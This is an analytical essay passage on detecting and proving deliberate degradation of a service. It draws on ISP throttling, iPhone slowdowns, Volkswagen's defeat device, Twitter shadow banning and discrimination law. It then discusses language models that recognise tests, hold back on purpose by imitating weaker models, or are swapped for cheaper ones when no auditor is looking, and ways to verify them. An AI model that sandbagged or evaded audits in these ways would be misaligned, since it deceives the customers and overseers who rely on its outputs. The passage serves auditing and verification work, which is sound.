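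The test does assume that the measurements are independent, which 100 measurements from one video replay are not, because many of them fall together if the phone signal weakens for ten seconds. With enough data, the test will also flag differences too small for anyone to notice. Wehe therefore requires a p-value below 5%, the same verdict from at least 95% of repeat tests on random subsets of the measurements, and a difference of at least 10% between the average speeds. If a pair of replays meets all three criteria, the app runs a second pair and warns the user only if both pairs agree. It randomizes the order of the two replays in case the first affects the second.

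### A million tests

Even two pairs of replays can give a wrong result on a bad connection, so Li and colleagues pooled the results of many users. Between January 2018 and January 2019, 126,249 people ran 1,045,413 tests on 2,735 internet providers. Of those providers, 144 had enough tests to analyse. The researchers combined the measurements for each provider and app, repeated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and then looked for signs of a fixed speed limit.

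Connections without a limit run at many different speeds, whereas those that hit a limit bunch together just around it. To find such bunches, the researchers used kernel density estimation, which draws a small bell curve around every measurement and adds the curves up:

f(x) = (1/nh) Σ_i K((x − x_i)/h)

Here x_i is the i-th of n measurements, K is the bell curve, and h sets its width. A cluster of similar speeds appears as a peak in f. For YouTube on the US carrier Sprint, f had peaks near 2 and 10 Mbps. The scrambled replays lacked the peak at 2 but also had the one at 10, so the peak at 10 had nothing to do with YouTube.

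In January 2018, only 4.8% of the YouTube tests on Sprint ran at that limit. If every connection would otherwise have run at 10 Mbps, the limit lowered the average speed by less than 4%, so a comparison of averages using Wehe's 10% rule would have missed it.

Li and colleagues found speed limits at 30 providers in seven countries, mostly on mobile networks in the United States and mostly for video. The most common limit was 1.5 Mbps. At nine other providers, original and scrambled traffic differed on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test but there was no fixed limit, and the researchers do not know the cause. To check the method, they bought SIM cards from the four largest US carriers and ran the tests themselves. Every case of throttling they found this way had already shown up in the pooled data.

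As with Comcast, the researchers could test the claim that throttling relieves busy networks, because they had daytime and night-time tests for 71 combinations of provider and app. Time of day had no apparent effect in 60 of these, and four had too little data. In the remaining seven, throttling appeared less often during busy hours, probably because the network was then too slow for the limit to make a difference.

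Sprint denied some of the findings. Wehe had detected throttling of Skype video on its network, with a p-value of 8 × 10⁻⁹⁴ in January 2018. The measurements are not independent, so the exact figure means little, but chance is not a plausible explanation. When the researchers asked about this in October 2018, a spokesperson said that Sprint did not "single out Skype or any individual content provider in this way". By then the Skype throttling had stopped. Laboratory tests in January 2019 confirmed that Skype ran normally but also showed that Sprint was still slowing certain video services.

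A positive result from Wehe doesn't show that the provider broke a promise, because the app has no access to the customer's contract. Several carriers openly sold cheaper plans with low-resolution video. It also doesn't show which network is responsible, since data may cross several on the way to the server, as Shmeis, Abdullah and colleagues point out. The video app itself may even cause a blurry picture. In the study by Li and colleagues, Netflix and Amazon by default chose a lower resolution on mobile connections than the network could carry.

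### Slowed iPhones, 2017

Primate Labs makes Geekbench, a program that measures how fast a phone or computer runs, and stores the scores that users upload. Its founder, Poole (2018), writes in *iPhone Performances and their Batteries* that some users complained in September 2017 that their iPhones had become slow, but the company could not reproduce the problem. In December someone wrote on Reddit that a new battery had restored an old iPhone to full speed. That was puzzling, because an ageing battery holds less charge but should not slow the processor.

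Poole took about 120,000 stored scores for two models, the iPhone 6s and the iPhone 7, and drew a density curve for each version of Apple's operating system, iOS. He left out scores from phones in low-power mode. Geekbench (2017) published the curves:

| iOS version | iPhone 6s | iPhone 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2.0 | One peak | One peak |
| 10.2.1 | One large peak and four smaller ones at lower scores | Same as before |
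| 11.2.0 (6s), 11.2.0 (7) | Smaller peaks more pronounced | Smaller peaks begin to appear |

Batteries wear out gradually and at different rates, so wear alone should have produced a smooth spread of scores. The scores instead formed separate peaks, which suggested that software was holding phones at a few set speeds. Poole also thought the change between versions was "too abrupt" for battery condition alone to explain. The iPhone 7's scores did not change with version 10.2.1, so a change in Geekbench itself is unlikely to have caused the peaks.

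People choose whether to upload their scores, and owners of slow phones may be more likely to run a speed test, especially after reading complaints. That would make the peaks at low scores taller, but it would not explain why the scores formed several separate peaks or why those peaks first appeared with a particular update.

Phones slowed down only when they had both the new software and a worn battery. Comparing scores across software versions pointed to the software, and replacing batteries pointed to the battery. iFixit, a repair company, replaced the batteries in four slow iPhones and found a much larger effect than it had expected.

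Apple responded on 20 December that old, cold or nearly empty batteries can't always supply enough current at peak demand (Gray, 2017, *Yes, Apple Is Slowing Down Your Old iPhone*). Some phones had been shutting down suddenly, and the update prevented this by limiting the processor. Eight days later Apple apologised for how it had communicated this. It denied that it would ever "degrade the user experience to drive customer upgrades" and cut the price of a new battery from $79 to $29 (Fortune, 2018).

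The density curves fit Apple's explanation, but they would look the same if Apple had wanted to sell more phones. Poole had noticed that the secrecy could increase sales whatever the motive, because owners who did not know about the limit would replace the phone instead of the battery.

Apple was penalized mainly for this secrecy. In February 2020 it agreed to pay €25 million in France for failing to tell owners that updates could slow their phones, as DW's *Apple fined €25 million for slowing iPhone software* (2020) reported. In November it agreed to pay $113 million to more than 30 US attorneys general, in addition to up to $500 million it had already agreed to pay consumers, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces $113 Million Settlement with Apple over iPhone Throttling* (2020). The states alleged that Apple had known about the battery problem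 and concealed it instead of replacing the batteries.

### Volkswagen, 2014 to 2015

Regulators measured the exhaust of new cars in a laboratory, on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, paid a team at West Virginia University to measure emissions on the road instead. According to Ferrara, their 2014 study found that Volkswagen diesels polluted substantially more on the road than in the laboratory. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation, and Volkswagen admitted it had installed software to cheat on the test.

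The laboratory result served as the control, and the statistic was the gap between it and the road measurement. Hills, cold weather and aggressive driving can raise emissions on the road even without cheating. Road tests alone could therefore show that the laboratory figures were a poor guide to real driving, but not that the car was detecting the laboratory test.

Emissions law makes the same distinction. A defeat device, the term Ferrara borrows for AI, is a component that detects test conditions and changes how the engine runs. According to Ferrara, such a device typically responds to steering and timing patterns that occur only on the test rollers, where the front wheels never turn a corner. An investigator can repeat the laboratory test with one change, a false steering signal. If emissions rise sharply, hills and cold weather can't be the reason.

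### Applying the methods to language models

How well these methods work for a language model depends on what the suspected trigger is. If it is the account type, the tester can send identical prompts from both types of account, which gives a control as good as Wehe's.

If the suspected trigger is the subject of the request, there is no equivalent of flipping the bits in network traffic. A network carries scrambled data as easily as a film because it doesn't have to interpret either, but scrambling a prompt changes the task given to the model. Even well-matched paired prompts differ in other ways, much as driving a car on the road differs from running it on rollers, so a small gap in performance is weak evidence of withholding.

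Language model customers also lack the kind of evidence that exposed Comcast. The reporters controlled the computers at both ends of the transfer, so they could prove that neither had sent the resets, which carried forged return addresses. A language model customer sees only one end, and a deliberately mediocre answer contains no similar forgery to detect.

Pooling results from many users would also help with language models. Primate Labs could compare scores from before and after an update because users had been uploading them all along. Customers of a language model could do the same by regularly running a small set of tasks and uploading the results with the date, settings and type of account.

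With pooled results, testers can use the shape of the distribution to tell whether a fall in the overall success rate from 50% to 30% affects all customers equally or comes from a rule that makes every task fail for 40% of them. Suppose each customer runs 20 tasks. If the decline is general, fewer than one customer in 1,000 will fail all 20, but under the rule, 40% will. In the second case, a chart of successes per customer would show two separate peaks, much like Poole's curves. Each customer has to run several tasks, because with one pass or fail per person both cases look the same.

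A model's reasoning length, token count and response time are even easier to analyze this way because each, like speed, is measured on a single scale. A fixed cap on reasoning would produce a peak at the cap, just as a 1.5 Mbps speed limit produces one at that speed. Testers would need to use the same tasks throughout, because a mix of easy and hard questions can produce two peaks even without a cap.

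The quality of a model's answers has no standard scale like megabits per second. A faster connection is better for everyone, so a rule like Wehe's 10% minimum is easy to interpret. A shorter answer may show less effort or may be clearer, and two careful markers may disagree about which. Testers therefore have to choose a measure of quality, and a provider can dispute that choice in a way that Sprint could not dispute the use of megabits per second.

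Glasnost could rely on the fastest run because interference only ever slows a connection down, but sampling luck can make a model's answer better or worse than usual. If a model solves a task half the time, the best of five answers is correct about 97% of the time. If its success rate falls to 30%, the best of five is still correct about 83% of the time, so a relative drop of 40% looks like one of about 14%. Testers have to use the average to measure the quality customers normally get.

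A system may recognise that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did when they were run on rollers. Dischinger and colleagues worried that internet providers would give special treatment to the servers for Glasnost, their throttling test, so they published the server software and let others run it at new addresses. Language models can easily recognise published benchmark questions too. For them, the closest equivalent to testing a car on the road is sending new, ordinary-looking work from many customers' normal accounts.

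## From a proven difference to a judgment about intent

A good test can show that a service treats some requests worse than others and that chance is a very unlikely explanation. This doesn't establish that the provider did it on purpose, because faults also worsen output systematically and so produce low p-values too. A study of hidden accounts on Twitter (now X) faced this problem.

### Twitter's hidden accounts

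In July 2018, Twitter was accused of "shadow banning". *Twitter and Shadow Banning* (2018) reports that the company defined this as deliberately making someone's posts impossible for others to find without the author's knowledge, and denied doing it. Twitter admitted that its search box had stopped suggesting hundreds of thousands of accounts, including those of some Republican politicians. Engadget's *Twitter again says it doesn't 'shadow ban'* (2018) reproduces the company's explanation that this was a technical issue, which also affected Democrats and many people with no connection to politics.

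Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, tested whether bugs could explain such restrictions. In April 2020 they collected data on more than 2.5 million profiles. In a random sample, 2.34% of accounts had limited visibility. They then applied a binomial test to each neighbourhood, meaning a group of accounts that interact with one another.

The test assumes that a bug hides each account with the same probability, independently of the others, just as a guesser has the same chance on every multiple-choice question. If that probability were 2.34%, a neighbourhood of 100 accounts should contain two or three hidden ones, and would contain ten or more only about once in 8,000 times. In the worst neighbourhood Le Merrer and colleagues found, 45.4% of accounts were hidden. Even if it had only 22 members, ten or more would be hidden by chance less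 than once in ten billion times, so the number of neighbourhoods they examined can't explain the result. An account with a hidden neighbour had a 9.3% chance of being hidden itself, about four times the rate in the random sample. They concluded that bugs were an unlikely explanation.

The calculation is correct, but it covers only bugs that are equally likely to affect every account. Most software instead fails for certain inputs, on certain machines or under certain settings, and users who have these in common will have the same problem.

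Twitter's own explanation of the 2018 fault describes a bug that would affect accounts in clusters. Monje (2019), in *Testimony of Carlos Monje*, told a US Senate subcommittee that Twitter had changed how search used one of its behaviour-based algorithms. The search box then stopped suggesting accounts that the algorithm rated as more likely to be abusive. This affected 600,000 accounts, including 53 that belonged to US politicians. The algorithm used signals about how accounts behave and interact, so it could easily have given linked accounts similar ratings. Twitter also believed that groups of users who boost each other's posts had lowered the Republicans' ratings by interacting with their accounts.

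Twitter fixed that fault within a day, so it can't have caused the clusters of April 2020. But a similar fault could have caused them, and so could a deliberate policy of hiding accounts that interact with rule-breakers. Clustering alone doesn't favour either explanation, so a more informative test would start from what each one predicts. For instance, if a bug affected one version of the app, hidden accounts should cluster among people using that version, and their neighbours on other versions should be unaffected.

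The Claude Code bug that affected only sessions left idle for an hour would also have failed the test for a uniform bug. Suppose it affected 5% of all sessions, but a team that often resumed old sessions had 12 bad ones out of 40. If bad sessions were spread evenly, the probability of 12 or more would be less than one in a million. The team could correctly reject chance, but it would be wrong to infer that Anthropic had singled it out, because the excess came from its habit of resuming old sessions.

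### Evidence for a policy, and faults that imitate it

Here, a policy is a rule or setting that the provider chose knowing it would make some answers worse. Several kinds of evidence make a policy more likely than a fault, but faults have also produced each kind.

A drop in performance that affects only a narrow group of requests looks designed, especially if a person would recognise the group as a meaningful category. Suppose answers about training large models get worse in English, French and Japanese, however the tester words the request. These requests share only their meaning, so a bug in how the software handles particular characters is unlikely to be the cause. But a bug in a system built to recognise meaning can produce the same pattern. A filter for dangerous chemistry might misclassify a pharmacist's questions as a poisoner's, and the drop would then be narrow and consistent across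 languages even though nobody wanted to weaken answers for pharmacists. The Twitter fault was of this kind, since it came from an algorithm designed to identify abusive accounts.

People also look for a motive, such as saving money. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any fault that shortens a model's answers or reasoning also makes it cheaper to run. Anthropic put length limits into Claude Code's instructions, which reduced computing, so a critic could easily have cited savings as the motive for the loss of coding quality that followed, but Anthropic had not foreseen that loss. The absence of a financial benefit is more informative, because a drop in quality that costs the provider money is unlikely to be a cost-saving policy, though it could still be a policy with another aim.

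A deliberate policy should also outlast software updates, whereas providers normally repair bugs once they find them. But a bug can last because the provider hasn't found it yet, and a fault in the software around a model can carry over to the next model. The length limits affected Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The idle-session bug affected two models and took Anthropic more than a week to track down. When Anthropic later had its own models review the faulty code, along with the related code they needed to understand it, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. Persistence is stronger evidence of intent once the provider has reproduced the problem, because it must then have decided not to fix it, or at least not to hurry.

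Paired prompts can show that quality recovers when the tester removes only the suspected trigger. This is good evidence of what causes the drop, and it makes inability or an overloaded server less likely. It is much weaker evidence of purpose, because unintended drops can also disappear when their trigger is removed. A customer would have avoided the Claude Code bug every time by starting a new session instead of returning to an idle one. Anthropic identified the length limits as a cause by removing lines from the instructions one by one and repeating its evaluations.

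A drop that begins on the day of a price change or product launch can also suggest intent. But companies change a lot of software around a launch, so faults are also more common then. The length limits went live together with Opus 4.7. At Twitter, the business decision and the fault both involved the same behavioural signals. According to TheWrap's *Twitter responds to shadowbanning scandal*, the company had begun using these signals in May 2018 to limit accounts that disrupted public conversation, and their use in search caused the missing suggestions.

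Some coincidences are also pure luck. Suppose a provider makes two business announcements a month and a critic counts any drop that starts within three days before or after one. If the two seven-day windows don't overlap, they cover 14 days out of 30, so nearly half of all faults would appear to coincide with a business decision.

### Weighing the evidence with Bayes' rule

Since none of this evidence is decisive, an investigator has to judge how much each piece should count. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a policy after seeing evidence E:

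P(policy | E) = P(E | policy) P(policy) / [P(E | policy) P(policy) + P(E | fault) P(fault)]

P(policy) is the prior, the probability before seeing E that the cause is a policy. P(E | policy) and P(E | fault) are the likelihoods, the probabilities of seeing E if the cause is a policy and if it is a fault, respectively.

Suppose a tester has ruled out chance and believes that 5% of drops like this one come from a policy and 95% from a fault. Among 1,000 such drops, 50 would come from a policy and 950 from a fault. The tester then finds that this drop is confined to one topic. If that is true of 90% of drops from a policy and 10% of drops from a fault, 45 of the 50 and 95 of the 950 remain. The probability that this drop comes from a policy is now 45 / 140, or about 32%.

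Next, the tester removes a cue from the prompt, such as the name of a rival AI company, and quality recovers. Say this happens with 90% of policies and 20% of faults. Then 40.5 of the remaining policies and 19 of the remaining faults would also pass this test, which raises the probability of a policy to 68%. There is still almost a one-in-three chance of a fault, even though both findings seem to point strongly to a policy.

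The result depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior probability of a policy | After finding the drop in one topic only | After quality also recovers without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 29% |
| 5% | 32% | 68% |
| 20% | 69% | 91% |
| 50% | 90% | 98% |

A defender of the provider who starts at 1% and a critic who starts at 50% can therefore agree on every experiment and still disagree about the cause. More evidence would bring them closer, but the defender would need three more independent findings as strong as the second one to pass 95%.

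Collecting more answers of the same kind doesn't help distinguish a policy from a fault. If the p-value falls from 0.001 to 0.000001, chance becomes a less plausible explanation, but a policy and a fault would both produce the smaller p-value given enough data, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for US judges, likewise lists the question "What Are the Rival Hypotheses?" separately from the question of statistical significance.

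The step from 32% to 68% also assumes that the two findings are independent once the cause is known, which may not be true. If a fault affects only requests about one topic, removing the words that mark the topic will often make it disappear. If this happens with 80% of such faults instead of 20%, 76 faults remain alongside the 40.5 policies. The second finding then raises the probability of a policy only from 32% to 35%, because it mostly repeats the first.

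Leaving out a possible explanation can cause a larger error. A model may do badly on a topic because it saw little good training text about it, which is neither a policy nor a fault. Suppose that of the 1,000 drops, 50 come from policies, 750 from faults and 200 from gaps in training, and that 80% of those gaps are confined to one topic. The first finding then leaves 45 policies, 75 faults and 160 gaps, so the probability of a policy is only 16%. CrowdStrike's finding about DeepSeek-R1 and Tibet had this problem, because a lack of regional training text was a plausible alternative explanation.

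All the likelihoods here are guesses, because nobody has a representative collection of policies and faults from which to count how many are confined to one topic. If 30% of faults were confined to one topic, instead of 10%, the first finding would raise the probability from 5% to only 14%. A prior based on known cases also leaves out hidden rules that nobody has discovered. The calculation is still useful because people have to state their assumptions to do it, and it often shows that they disagree about how common policies are rather than about the test.

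### How US discrimination law infers purpose

Courts faced this problem long before language models existed. Many American discrimination claims require proof of intent, and decision-makers rarely admit to it, so judges have worked out when they can infer it from statistics.

In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the grand juries of Hidalgo County in Texas. Commissioners there chose the candidates by a procedure that left them a lot of discretion. Mexican-Americans made up 79.1% of the population. Of the 870 people whom the county summoned over 11 years, about 688 should therefore have been Mexican-American, but only 339 were. The Court measured the gap in standard deviations:

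SD = √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12

The shortfall of 349 is about 29 standard deviations, and chance would produce one that large less than once in 10¹⁴⁰ cases. The Court remarked that in large samples, a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. (Two correspond to a p-value of about 5%, and three to about 0.3%.)

The Court did not treat this number as proof of intent. Partida, the convicted man who brought the case, had to show that the group was a distinct class that had received different treatment, and that the county had substantially under-represented it over a significant period. The selection procedure supported his case because it was open to abuse and Spanish surnames made the group easy to identify. Together these facts made a *prima facie* case, which is sufficient unless the other side answers it.

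The burden then shifted to the state to explain the disparity. Texas called the judge who had appointed the commissioners, but not the commissioners themselves, the only people who could explain how they had picked the names. The Court noted that a commissioner's simple denial would not have been enough either. It also considered an innocent explanation, that the commissioners had passed over people with no schooling. Excluding them would have reduced the expected share from 79% to 65%, still far above the actual 39%. The Court said a state might be able to explain such a disparity in another case, but Texas had not.

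A few months later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977) showed how much depends on the comparison group. The federal government had accused a school district near St. Louis of discriminating against Black teachers. Over two years, 15 of the 405 teachers it hired were Black:

| Comparison group | Black share of teachers | Expected hires | Gap in standard deviations |
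|---|---|---|---|
| City and county of St. Louis | 15.4% | 62 | More than 6 |
| County only | 5.7% | 23 | Less than 2 |

The district argued that the city didn't belong in the comparison because its schools had a policy of keeping half their teaching staff Black. The Court sent the case back so that a trial judge could decide which figure was fairer. Justice Stevens dissented, noting that a third of the district's new teachers had lived in the city. More hiring data would not have settled which figure was fairer. A tester who compares a model's answers on a suspected topic with its answers on easier questions has the same problem, because collecting more answers won't settle whether the comparison is fair.

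For claims by individual employees, courts often use a procedure with three steps, which dates from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). The Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026) sets it out:

1. The employee presents facts that allow an inference of discrimination, for example that she was qualified and the employer preferred someone outside her group.
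2. The employer gives a legitimate reason for its decision.
3. The employee gets a chance to show that this reason is a pretext.

The third step matters most in technical disputes, because outsiders can often test a stated reason. Comcast said that it interfered with file sharing only when its network was congested, but Topolski found the same interference at all hours. Similarly, if a provider blames poor answers on heavy demand, outsiders can check whether quality recovers at quiet times. If it does not, the explanation is wrong, though the provider may have made an honest mistake about its own system.

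Justice Thomas criticized the three-step procedure in a separate 2025 opinion, writing that it has no basis in the text of the law and doesn't account for decisions with mixed motives. The objection about mixed motives also applies to AI providers. A company may shorten a model's reasoning to speed up answers and to save money. If it mentions only speed, the reason it gives is true but incomplete. The Supreme Court declined to reconsider the procedure in January 2026, according to JD Supra's *The U.S. Supreme Court Rejects the Opportunity to Overturn McDonnell Douglas*. Some appeals courts now treat it as optional, as Woods Rogers' *One Year After Ames* describes, and weigh all the evidence together, which is closer to how Bayes' rule works.

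Voting law has recently moved towards requiring evidence of intent. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) held that a central section of the Voting Rights Act imposes liability only if the circumstances support a "strong inference" of intentional discrimination. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting*, the ruling significantly narrowed the claims that voters can bring against electoral maps. How much outsiders have to prove therefore depends partly on how the law defines the wrong. Under a rule against harmful effects, they would not have to prove intent.

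These cases don't transfer directly to software. In Hidalgo County, people picked the names, and they could hardly have picked so few Mexican-Americans for 11 years by accident. Software can repeat one mistake millions of times, so a gap of 29 standard deviations between two groups of prompts is much weaker evidence of purpose. Judges have also disagreed about how to treat accidents. In *Ricketts v. City of Hartford* (1996), another jury-selection case, the Second Circuit majority thought *Castaneda* did not apply because the disparity came from "mishaps and botches" rather than a considered policy. A judge writing separately replied that nobody had shown a considered policy in *Castaneda* either, only a large disparity that the state had failed to explain.

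The shifting burden may be the more useful idea for AI. A customer who has found a large, repeatable drop in performance tied to one trigger can't see why it happens, but the provider can investigate. The customer can then reasonably expect an explanation that goes beyond a statement that the provider never degrades its models.

### Four senses of "intentional"

Even with a full explanation, people may disagree about whether the provider acted intentionally, because they use the word in different senses. The U.S. Supreme Court's 1979 decision in *Personnel Administrator of Mass. v. Feeney* separates three of these senses. A Massachusetts law gave veterans absolute preference for many government jobs. Very few veterans were women, so the law kept most women out of those jobs, and one woman sued.

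The state had chosen the rule and must have foreseen the harm, since every legislator must have known that most veterans were men. But the Court held that a discriminatory purpose requires the legislature to have acted at least partly "because of" the harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it, and it found no evidence of that. The Court accepted that nearly inevitable harm can support a strong inference that somebody wanted it, but called such an inference "a working tool, not a synonym for proof". Here the law had another purpose, to reward veterans, and it also disadvantaged many men.

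Justice Marshall dissented, arguing that a legislature can want both to help one group and to hold back another, and that courts can seldom identify a single dominant purpose. He thought it should be enough that the improper aim played an appreciable role in the decision.

Concealment is a fourth sense, and it is largely separate from the other three. A company can hide a change that it believes to be harmless, or openly announce one that it knows will make answers worse. These cases show different combinations:

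| Case | Chosen change | Foreseen harm | Aimed-at harm | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts veterans' preference | Yes | Yes | No, the Court held | No |
| Missing Twitter suggestions, 2018 | Yes, new use of signals in search | No, according to Twitter | No, according to Twitter | Disputed |
| Claude Code's lower default effort | Yes | Yes, a small loss | No | No |
| Claude Fable 5's rule on frontier AI work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, during use |

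All four involve a change the provider chose to make, so each is deliberate in the weakest sense. A provider that foresees worse answers and accepts them is withholding, even if it doesn't want them to be worse. To determine what a provider foresaw, an investigator usually needs the provider's test results from before the release.

One way to tell whether a provider intended harm or only foresaw it is to ask whether it would still want the change if the change did no harm. Anthropic would have been happy for Claude Code to answer faster without losing quality, but the Fable 5 rule would have been pointless if the targeted answers had stayed as good as before. Outsiders can sometimes test this indirectly by comparing the time and tokens used for weaker and normal answers. If the weaker answers use just as much of both, the purpose probably wasn't to save time or computing. If they use less,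 the purpose could still have been to weaken them, since a rule meant to do that could also make answers shorter.

Disputes about concealment often depend on definitions. Twitter denied shadow banning, which it defined narrowly as making posts impossible for anyone but their author to find. The company openly said that it ranked posts and search results. *Flashback former Twitter CEO said company did not shadow ban*, from the conservative news site The Post Millennial, relays later reporting by the journalist Bari Weiss that Twitter used "visibility filtering" internally and had put a "Search Blacklist" tag on the talk-show host Dan Bongino. Critics called this shadow banning under another name. If the reporting is right, Twitter's denial could be literally true and still mislead a user whose posts had become hard to find.

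Secrecy suggests that a company expected people to react if they knew, but it may have feared evasion rather than anger. Monje told the Senate subcommittee that Twitter used thousands of signals partly so that nobody could manipulate its rankings, and publishing them would make manipulation easier. A provider that hides a safety filter can make the same argument. To judge whether this was the real reason, an investigator would have to know who the company thought would get around the filter, and whether it also considered how ordinary customers would respond.

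## What records and inside access can show

An investigator has to see a provider's internal tests, settings and messages to learn what it foresaw and why it kept a change secret. These records can also help show whether the provider withheld anything at all, because a provider that expects its model's outputs to be tested can pass the tests while giving other customers worse answers.

### How a provider can pass an output test

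Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied how a dishonest provider might hide that it is substituting a cheaper model for the genuine one. In the most direct method, the provider compares every incoming request with a list of known benchmark questions, sends those that match or nearly match to the genuine model, and sends the rest to the cheaper one. The provider can also watch for behaviour typical of auditors, such as sending the same prompt many times, and substitute less often while that behaviour continues.

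A provider doesn't need to recognise testers if the substitute is similar enough to the original model. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell four open models from compressed 8-bit versions of themselves. The classifiers were right 49% to 52% of the time, no better than chance, although the same approach had distinguished unrelated models about 98% of the time in earlier research. Benchmark scores hardly differed either. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 78.2% on the MMLU test, and its compressed version scored 77.8%.

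Detection is even harder when a service mixes the two models. When a compressed version produced only a fifth of the answers, the MMD test flagged the service about 5% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate. Newer tests such as API-TAIL work better on mixtures, but they too can be applied only to the answers the tester receives.

### What a perfect imitation would hide

A model that holds back on its own initiative could also escape detection. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) proves that no test that looks only at answers can detect a model that exactly imitates a weaker one.

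The proof describes each tester and each model by a partition, which divides all possible inputs into groups whose members the tester or model can't tell apart. If a model can tell apart every pair of inputs that the tester can, it can act as if it saw no more than the tester does, and the tester can't detect the pretence. But a model can't pretend to distinguish two inputs that it can't tell apart. It must give both the same reply, so a tester who tries both will catch an error whenever they need different replies.

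Mahran's example uses 20 worked solutions. Each has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. The model receives one of them and has to send back a solution that looks the same to the judge. Suppose it receives a flawed solution with the answer 8:

| Model | Its reply | Judge who reads only the answer | Judge who also reads the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the flaw but hides this | Valid, 8 | Pass | Fail |
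| Can't see flaws | Valid, 8 | Pass | Fail |
| Can't see flaws and misreads 8 as 3 | Valid, 3 | Fail | Fail |

The model that hides its ability and the one that can't see flaws give the same replies to all 20 solutions, so neither judge can tell them apart. If the judge who reads only the answer took every failure as a sign of concealment, that judge would accuse only the model that misread the 8, which is hiding nothing.

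The proof assumes that a reply depends only on what the model detects in the current input, so the model carries no memory from one test to the next. If the model samples its text, the random seed counts as part of the input. The proof also assumes that a model either detects a difference or doesn't, whereas real models often detect one partially. Most importantly, it shows that a perfect imitation exists, but not that any real model could find one, because the model would have to predict how the weaker one behaves on every question the tester might ask.

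The central point, that identical answers give identical evidence, is almost a truism, but it helps in deciding where to direct effort. Harder questions and cleverer prompts can catch a careless imitation but not an exact one. Fine-tuning and noise injection change the model, so they fall outside the proof and can sometimes reveal an ability that questions can't. The proof also applies when the "model" is a whole service, including its prompts and software. If a service behaves exactly as an honest one with a weaker model would, customers can't tell from its answers that it is holding back.

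Mahran also shows that a model that controls one source of evidence can hide only what all the other sources miss, provided the tester checks the sources against each other and the model can't influence the others. A system log that the model can't write to adds independent evidence, whereas the model's explanation of its answer doesn't, because the model writes that too. But the provider may still control the log, so an auditor who suspects the provider needs evidence that the provider can't easily fake.

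### Recomputing an answer

Log-probabilities are the easiest of this evidence to publish. A tester who has the weights can run the same text through a local copy of the model and compare the results with the published numbers, token by token. Steering, compression and hidden instructions all shift these numbers, but the tester can't tell from a mismatch alone which one is the cause. Cai and colleagues found small differences even when the same model ran on different software versions or types of chip, so the tester has to allow for small mismatches.

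The provider has to return the log-probabilities. Of 11 services that Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025, four, including Anthropic, returned none. Outsiders also have no local copy of a closed model to compare with. A provider that recognises an audit can return genuine log-probabilities only for the audit's requests.

Reproducible inference would allow a stricter check. If the provider records the full prompt, settings, software version and random seed, someone else with the weights can rerun the request and should get the same text. This doesn't work on ordinary services. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries to several of them with random sampling switched off, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models. The check would require slower, repeatable software, like the routines Horace He tested, and probably the same type of chip.

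The main advantage of recomputing is that the auditor can choose which requests to check after the provider has answered them. Customers could hand over answers from their ordinary work, which the provider had no reason to treat as a test. If the provider tampered with 1% of the answers, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered answer. The auditor would need about 10,000 to have the same chance of catching a rule as narrow as the one in Claude Fable 5, unless they picked answers on the suspected subject.

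If recomputing an answer gives the same result, that is strong evidence that the recorded weights, prompt and settings produced it. A match doesn't show that the customer paid for those settings. It also doesn't rule out a fault in the recorded software, because the fault will reappear in the recomputed answer. The check requires someone outside the provider to hold the weights, which developers of closed models are unlikely to permit.

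Cryptography can let customers verify which model produced a response without seeing the model's weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype based on zkSNARKs, which are short proofs that a computation was done correctly and which can keep its inputs secret. The provider first commits to a model, in effect by publishing a fingerprint of its weights, and then proves that this model produced each response. Anthropic says it built FlashProve because judging a model by its output alone "is unreliable".

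The drawback is the overhead, which Pogorelec (2026) puts at 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. (MoE, or mixture-of-experts, models use only part of their weights for each token.) If that figure refers to computing, proving one answer in a hundred would nearly double the total computation. The proof also ties the answer to a model but not to the customer's original words, so a provider could rewrite the request first and still produce a valid proof for the rewritten version.

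### Hardware that certifies what ran

Trusted hardware offers a similar guarantee with much less overhead. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that the machine's owner can't secretly alter. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software and data loaded there and signs it with a key from the manufacturer. The customer compares this fingerprint with the expected one, a check called attestation. The sealed area must also sign or encrypt the replies, or the provider could show a genuine signed fingerprint and answer from another machine.

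Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests at a time, the protected version produced 943 tokens per second instead of 971, about 3% slower, and the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, it was 15% slower. These figures are encouraging, but the experiment didn't cover models spread across many chips, as the largest are.

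Attestation defeats the trick of recognising the auditor, as long as the customer can check every reply. But the certificate covers only what the hardware measured:

| What the hardware measures | What the provider can no longer hide | What it can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| The main weights | Another model, compressed weights | Steering vector, fine-tuned add-on, rewritten prompt, less reasoning |
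| The weights and everything loaded by the program that runs the model | Also a steering vector or add-on | A prompt rewritten, or effort lowered, before the request arrives |
| All software and settings from the customer's connection to the reply | Also filters, routing, prompts and effort | Why it chose them |

Attesting only the weights would not have revealed any of the three methods that Anthropic listed for Fable 5, because all three leave the original weights intact.

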